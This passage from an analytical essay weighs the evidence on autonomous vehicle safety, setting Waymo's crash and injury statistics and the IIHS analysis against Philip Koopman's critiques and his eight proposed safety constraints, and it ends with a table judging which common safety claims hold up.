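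Their example is the 2018 Uber crash, a death that came after far fewer AV miles than human drivers average per death. Earlier that month, Watney and Scribner had asked in Techdirt why anyone would take AVs off the road "when no one has been harmed". A single death is weak evidence about the long-run rate, but it shows that early testing had already killed someone while its benefit was still a forecast. Waymo's record has since weakened this reply. The company now has evidence of a reduction in crashes, though its head of safety research told Zipper that it hadn't driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

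Koopman also argues that the fair comparison for a new robotaxi is a new conventional car with the latest safety systems. The average car on the road is more than ten years old and lacks many of these systems. Koopman and Widen imagine AVs with a death rate 10% below average, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking and the computer driver makes the car less safe. They call this a "risk subsidy". The nearest real case they cite is a feature that a human has to supervise. After adjustment for other differences, its early adopters crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off.

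The new-car comparison is the right one for judging the computer driver, or for deciding whether to spend money on AVs or on driver assistance. It is less suitable for estimating how many deaths a delay would cause, because that number depends on the cars people would use in the meantime. Someone who can't take a robotaxi may ride in a ten-year-old sedan instead. Over several decades the two comparisons converge, because today's safety systems will spread to most cars. Users of the RAND model can account for this by choosing how safe ordinary cars become.

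Koopman's third reply, about testing, is that the hope of someday saving lives is not "an excuse to do real harm to real people" by cutting corners on safety. In July 2023 he told Congress that companies had significant incentives to cut corners (Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). Koopman and Widen describe the ethical problem as a transfer of risk, in which people on the road today bear extra danger so that later road users will be safer.

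Schneier quotes someone who wrote a book on AVs as saying that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths. The decision to stop a trial should depend on whether patients on the drug do worse than the other patients, not on deaths alone. But patients in a drug trial agreed to take part, unlike pedestrians near a test vehicle.

Preventing this kind of harm need not delay AVs by much. Safe Autonomy recommends requiring companies to follow SAE J3018, an industry standard that covers the qualifications and training of the human safety drivers in test vehicles and places no limits on the self-driving technology. New York City already required it in 2021. AV proponents who oppose such a rule would have to show that it slows development so much that the delay causes more deaths than the rule prevents.

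### What Koopman says about the RAND study

Koopman and Widen write that the RAND study popularized the idea that AVs should go on the road once they are 10% better than human drivers. That overstates Kalra's position, since she expected the right threshold to be higher. Koopman and Widen add that the public will object to a pattern of crashes that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total deaths fall. They don't dispute the number of lives in RAND's scenarios in either comment.

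In Safe Autonomy (January 2023), Koopman made a case for aiming to build AVs 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers before deploying them at scale. The study creates more difficulty for this position. Ten times safer means 90% fewer deaths, the strictest policy Kalra and Groves tested, and in their scenarios waiting for it never saved lives in the long term. Koopman wanted much of the margin because teams can't predict safety accurately. A team that expects its AV to be 100 times safer could be wrong by a factor of ten, and one that expects a 10% improvement could easily release something worse than a human driver. The RAND comparison leaves out that risk because it assumes the AVs achieve the 10% improvement.

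Koopman and Kalra agree that a backlash against automated vehicles is a risk. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had hit her, and GM closed Cruise in December 2024. Koopman concluded in Safe Autonomy that one company "doing one ill-advised thing" can hurt the entire industry. Deploying too quickly can therefore delay the technology, although Waymo kept expanding after the Cruise crash.

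### When an operator has a good record

Second Thoughts makes a narrower argument that avoids most of Koopman's objections. It would limit deployment to vehicles with a proven record, and in autumn 2025 it found that only Waymo had one. It argues that nothing excuses delaying a company with such a record, and that governments should speed up approvals for depots and charging.

A regulator can expect delaying such a company to lead to more deaths, even without statistical certainty. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. If deaths fell by only half that proportion, delaying the hypothetical billion-mile fleet by a year would lead to about four more deaths.

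Koopman has reasons to doubt such an estimate. Companies update their software often, and he told Zipper that they should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after major updates. A faulty update could also affect every car in a fleet at once. In a reply to a reader, Koopman called Waymo's claims overstated and said they would not apply to other companies even if true. These doubts make the estimate less certain, but they don't reduce the expected number of deaths from delay to zero unless a disastrous update is likely enough to cancel the safety gain.

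By 2026 Koopman had accepted much of the case against waiting. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he writes that once AVs are on average no worse than comparable human drivers, waiting for a better average is no reason to hold them back. That is a lower bar for average safety than RAND's 10% improvement. But he also requires AVs to meet several other safety constraints, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Once they meet all of them, he sees "no reason to insist that perfect be the enemy of the good".

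Second Thoughts and Koopman still disagree about what should happen when a company's cars kill fewer people overall but fail one of the other constraints, for example by driving past stopped school buses. Second Thoughts would continue the rollout while the company fixes the problem. Koopman considers an AV unacceptable if it violates even one constraint, however good its average safety. He accepts that this may mean saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" at first, and expects the public to accept AVs only on those terms. If the company can fix the fault in a few days, the two positions hardly differ in practice. If the fix takes a year and the cars stay parked, Koopman's position leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented.

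## What safety benefits can be claimed

A company that wants to claim that its automated vehicles (AVs) kill fewer people than human drivers needs enough miles to rule out luck. American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be:

e^(−m / 100 million)

After 100 million miles that chance is still 37%, so a clean record of that length proves little. It falls to 5% when:

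m = 100 million × ln(20) ≈ 300 million miles

The operator of a fleet that drives 300 million miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is below the rate for human drivers. One death raises the required distance to about 474 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 630 million.

### Old miles and new software

This calculation treats every mile as a test of the same driver in the same conditions. Koopman wants companies to restart their mileage count after major software updates, and thinks new equipment and new operating areas also make past miles a worse guide. Waymo pools miles from all its software versions. It replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers pool data from several manufacturers' emergency braking systems in the same way.

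Testing each software version separately would take too long. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have to drive for a year and a half without changing the software to reach 300 million miles on one version.

Some evidence suggests that software updates have not undone the safety gains so far. Studies put the crash rate of Google's early self-driving cars 64% below that of human drivers in 2017, and Waymo's 55% below in 2024 and 68% below in 2026. The studies' methods differ too much to show a trend, and a good safety record doesn't rule out a future update that makes the cars less safe.

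Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. By the end of that month its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, with 87% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. They had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the record provides little evidence about winter driving.

### The robotaxi record in late 2026

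These are Waymo's results through June 2026, in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The smallest reduction in injury crashes was 48%, for rear-end crashes.

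Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. For the injury comparison, it also adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It has no mileage data to adjust for time of day.

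Waymo's researchers published their latest peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) produced IIHS's 68% figure by a different method. They read the descriptions of 736 AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. For all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on just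 two crashes.

Waymo's injury crash rate is below that of human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends on which one is used. Human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS data, less than half the 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark. IIHS used whole urban areas (San Francisco's includes Oakland) and made no allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the IIHS benchmark, even though it includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported.

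Two other explanations account for only part of the gap. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so nobody inside could be hurt. But its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Newer cars also crash less, which is why Koopman wants to compare robotaxis with new conventional cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made this comparison with 25 million miles of insurance data. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages.

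Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* attempts a comparison anyway, but warns that it takes "a dizzying number of assumptions".

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes the two fatal crashes that had involved Waymo cars by January 2026. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the motorcyclist.

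The simpler way to count these deaths is by the number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo, which is two. Koopman prefers to divide each death by the number of vehicles in the crash. Seven vehicles were in the first crash and three in the second, so Waymo's share is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 deaths. Over the 127 million miles Waymo had reported by then, average human drivers would have been involved in about 2.3 fatal crashes, or had a share of 1.6 deaths by Koopman's method. Waymo looks about average on the first count and 70% safer on the second, so the record was too short to show whether Waymo has fewer deaths per mile than human drivers.

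More miles have helped, but Waymo still has too few to show that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, there would be about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's category for serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so its cars were probably in two or three fatal ones. At the human rate, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, and the chance of three or fewer about 15%. The evidence favors Waymo, but both probabilities exceed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

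The June figures also predate a death in Dallas in August. Police said a car hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

### The dispute over Waymo's record

In January 2026 Zipper concluded that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one. Henry Liu, a researcher he quoted, called Waymo's numbers "very good and promising" but said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of AV safety.

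Kelsey Piper, who wrote the reply in The Argument, made three main points:

- Cities have to decide about particular companies, so a lack of data on other robotaxis is no reason to doubt Waymo.
- When deaths are too rare to compare, researchers should use injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough.
- Zipper had compared human deaths per mile with Waymo's *involvements* in fatal crashes per mile. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so this made Waymo look about twice as deadly as it was.

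Piper disclosed that her wife works for Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.

Piper is right about crashes and injuries, and her case is stronger now than when she made it. Timothy Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI told her that the analysis would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo, but that nobody else had done it. IIHS did it six months later, although it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Piper and Zipper agree that the data on deaths are too sparse.

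A newer dispute is about how Waymo compares with professional drivers. Impact NYC claims in a report that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death than New York City's for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) says this is wrong. Waymo has had only about three such crashes, so neither side can estimate its rate very precisely.

### How far the record has overtaken Koopman

Koopman told Congress in July 2023 that there was "no evidence yet" that automated driving would improve the US road death rate. Robotaxi companies had each driven one to three million miles, and he said the industry needed at least 100 million more to support a claim about deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* that October, Koopman (2023) compared declaring victory on safety to getting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon. The companies had each driven about five million miles in San Francisco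 by then.

Waymo has since passed his minimum, but that figure was too low to prove much, given the 37% chance. In 2026 he told The New Republic that Waymo would "have to go a billion miles" before anyone knew how deaths would turn out. That is ten times his earlier figure, but reasonable. Human drivers would cause about ten deaths over a billion miles, so a fleet would need to cause four or fewer to show that it was safer. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate would do so 95% of the time, and one with a 50% lower rate only 44% of the time. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach a billion miles in about three and a half years.

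Koopman is still right that no company has enough data on deaths. He also told The New Republic that companies lack the data to claim they are "safer than people", but Waymo now has enough data to make that claim about injury crashes. His complaint that Waymo overstates its case applies to the company's earlier claim to be "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities", which The New Republic says Waymo has walked back. On its safety page, Waymo now claims fewer injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments.

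### Koopman's eight constraints

In his 2026 essay, Koopman treats *positive risk balance*, meaning that AVs cause no more harm on average than comparable human-driven vehicles, as necessary but not sufficient, so even a proven reduction in deaths wouldn't satisfy him. An average can hide *risk hot spots*, which are patterns of incidents with a common feature, such as one type of victim or one recurring driving failure. His examples include driving into floodwater and blocking fire trucks, which he counts as safety problems even when nobody is hurt.

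He proposes eight constraints, all of which an AV must meet:

- *Positive risk balance*: the condition just described.
- *Defensive driving*: the AV avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would, including crashes that would be someone else's fault.
- *No risk transfer*: it doesn't substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, such as pedestrians.
- *Absence of unreasonable risk*: the company has corrected every known defect that would justify a recall.
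- *Road rules*: the AV breaks them only where a reasonable human driver would.
- *Non-negligence*: it does nothing that could cost a human driver their license.
- *Industry standards*: the company follows the industry's own safety and security standards. (Koopman is the primary author of one of them.)
- *Transportation system risk*: AVs don't increase total harm per resident by adding traffic or drawing people away from safer transit.

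Koopman had already presented three of these to Congress in 2023: industry standards, no risk transfer and non-negligence. At the time, he treated crash rates as a long-term measure because companies had driven too few miles for a useful comparison.

Each constraint covers risks that the others can miss. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Engineers might find no specific defect to recall, so the cars could pass the test of absence of unreasonable risk. But the roads would be more dangerous than they are today, and the cars would fail on positive risk balance and defensive driving.

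Koopman doesn't set numerical limits, and small samples make some of the constraints hard to apply. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. A regulator who enforced "no risk transfer" on that evidence might have stopped the service. Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

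### The school-crosswalk thought experiment

Koopman defends the extra constraints with a scenario he doesn't expect. In it, AVs replace every car overnight, and annual US road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding AV that has just run a red light. He predicts that headlines about the children would leave little attention for the 30,000 lives saved, and he considers that reaction reasonable.

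If the only alternative were to bring back human drivers, rejecting this outcome would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and public anger doesn't make those deaths matter less. But engineers could fix such a specific fault, or cities could keep AVs out of school zones until it was fixed. The example is a good argument for dealing with hot spots urgently, but a weaker one for taking every AV off the road in the meantime.

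In his second example, which is harder to dismiss, robotaxi riders face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to 22,600, while total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. Riders would benefit while pedestrians bore the extra risk, and a lower total doesn't show whether that is fair.

### Design margins and deployment thresholds

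Koopman's first constraint applies to an AV's actual safety when deployed, and requires only that it be no worse than human drivers on average. This is compatible with his January 2023 case for designing AVs to be 10 to 100 times safer, because the design margin allows for errors in a team's safety prediction.

Suppose a team underestimates its AV's death rate by a factor of five. If it was aiming for ten times safer than human drivers, the AV will still be twice as safe, but if it was aiming for 10% safer, the AV will be 4.5 times as deadly (0.9 × 5). Most of the need for this margin for error disappears once the cars have driven enough miles to measure the death rate directly, but it returns after a major update, when the team must rely on predictions again.

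### When more driving cancels the gain

All of these rates are per mile, so they don't show what happens to total harm if AVs lead people to travel more. The change in total crashes is:

(1 − reduction per mile) × (1 + increase in miles)

For the AVs in Zipper's example, which are 20% safer, a 25% increase in driving would cancel the gain (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Canceling an 80% reduction would take a 400% increase, to five times the current level of driving. Waymo therefore understates its own case when it writes that driving would have to grow by more than 80% to offset its reduction of over 80%.

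That figure applies only if each trip would otherwise have been by car. Someone who switches from a train or bus to a robotaxi takes on more risk, because transit is safer per passenger-mile than driving. Koopman therefore wants to measure deaths per resident as well as per mile.

A reader of Koopman's essay replied that people could not otherwise have made some of the extra trips, and that the value of those trips has to be weighed against the added risk. The reader pointed out that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstates would also prevent crashes, but society wouldn't accept it. This argument is a good reason not to treat every extra mile as a harm, though it doesn't apply to trips people would otherwise have made by train.

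### Which claims hold up

The evidence through late 2026 supports some common claims about AV safety better than others:

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? | Reason or necessary limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers where they operate." | Yes | Waymo and IIHS both found this, using different benchmarks. |
| "Waymo has cut serious-injury crashes by 95%." | With limits | The company should add that this rests on about three crashes and its own benchmark. |
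| "Waymo is safer than human drivers." | With limits | This holds for crashes and injuries on surface streets in its current areas, compared with average drivers. |
| "Waymo will be just as safe in new cities." | With limits | Atlanta is encouraging, but Waymo has no comparable record in snow. |
| "Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile." | No | There are too few miles to tell. |
| "Robotaxis are safer than human drivers." | No | Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to check. |
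| "We don't know whether Waymo's cars crash less often." | No | The crash data are sufficient, even though the data on deaths are not. |
| "AVs will prevent 94% of crashes." | No | The figure describes human drivers and says nothing about how AVs perform. |
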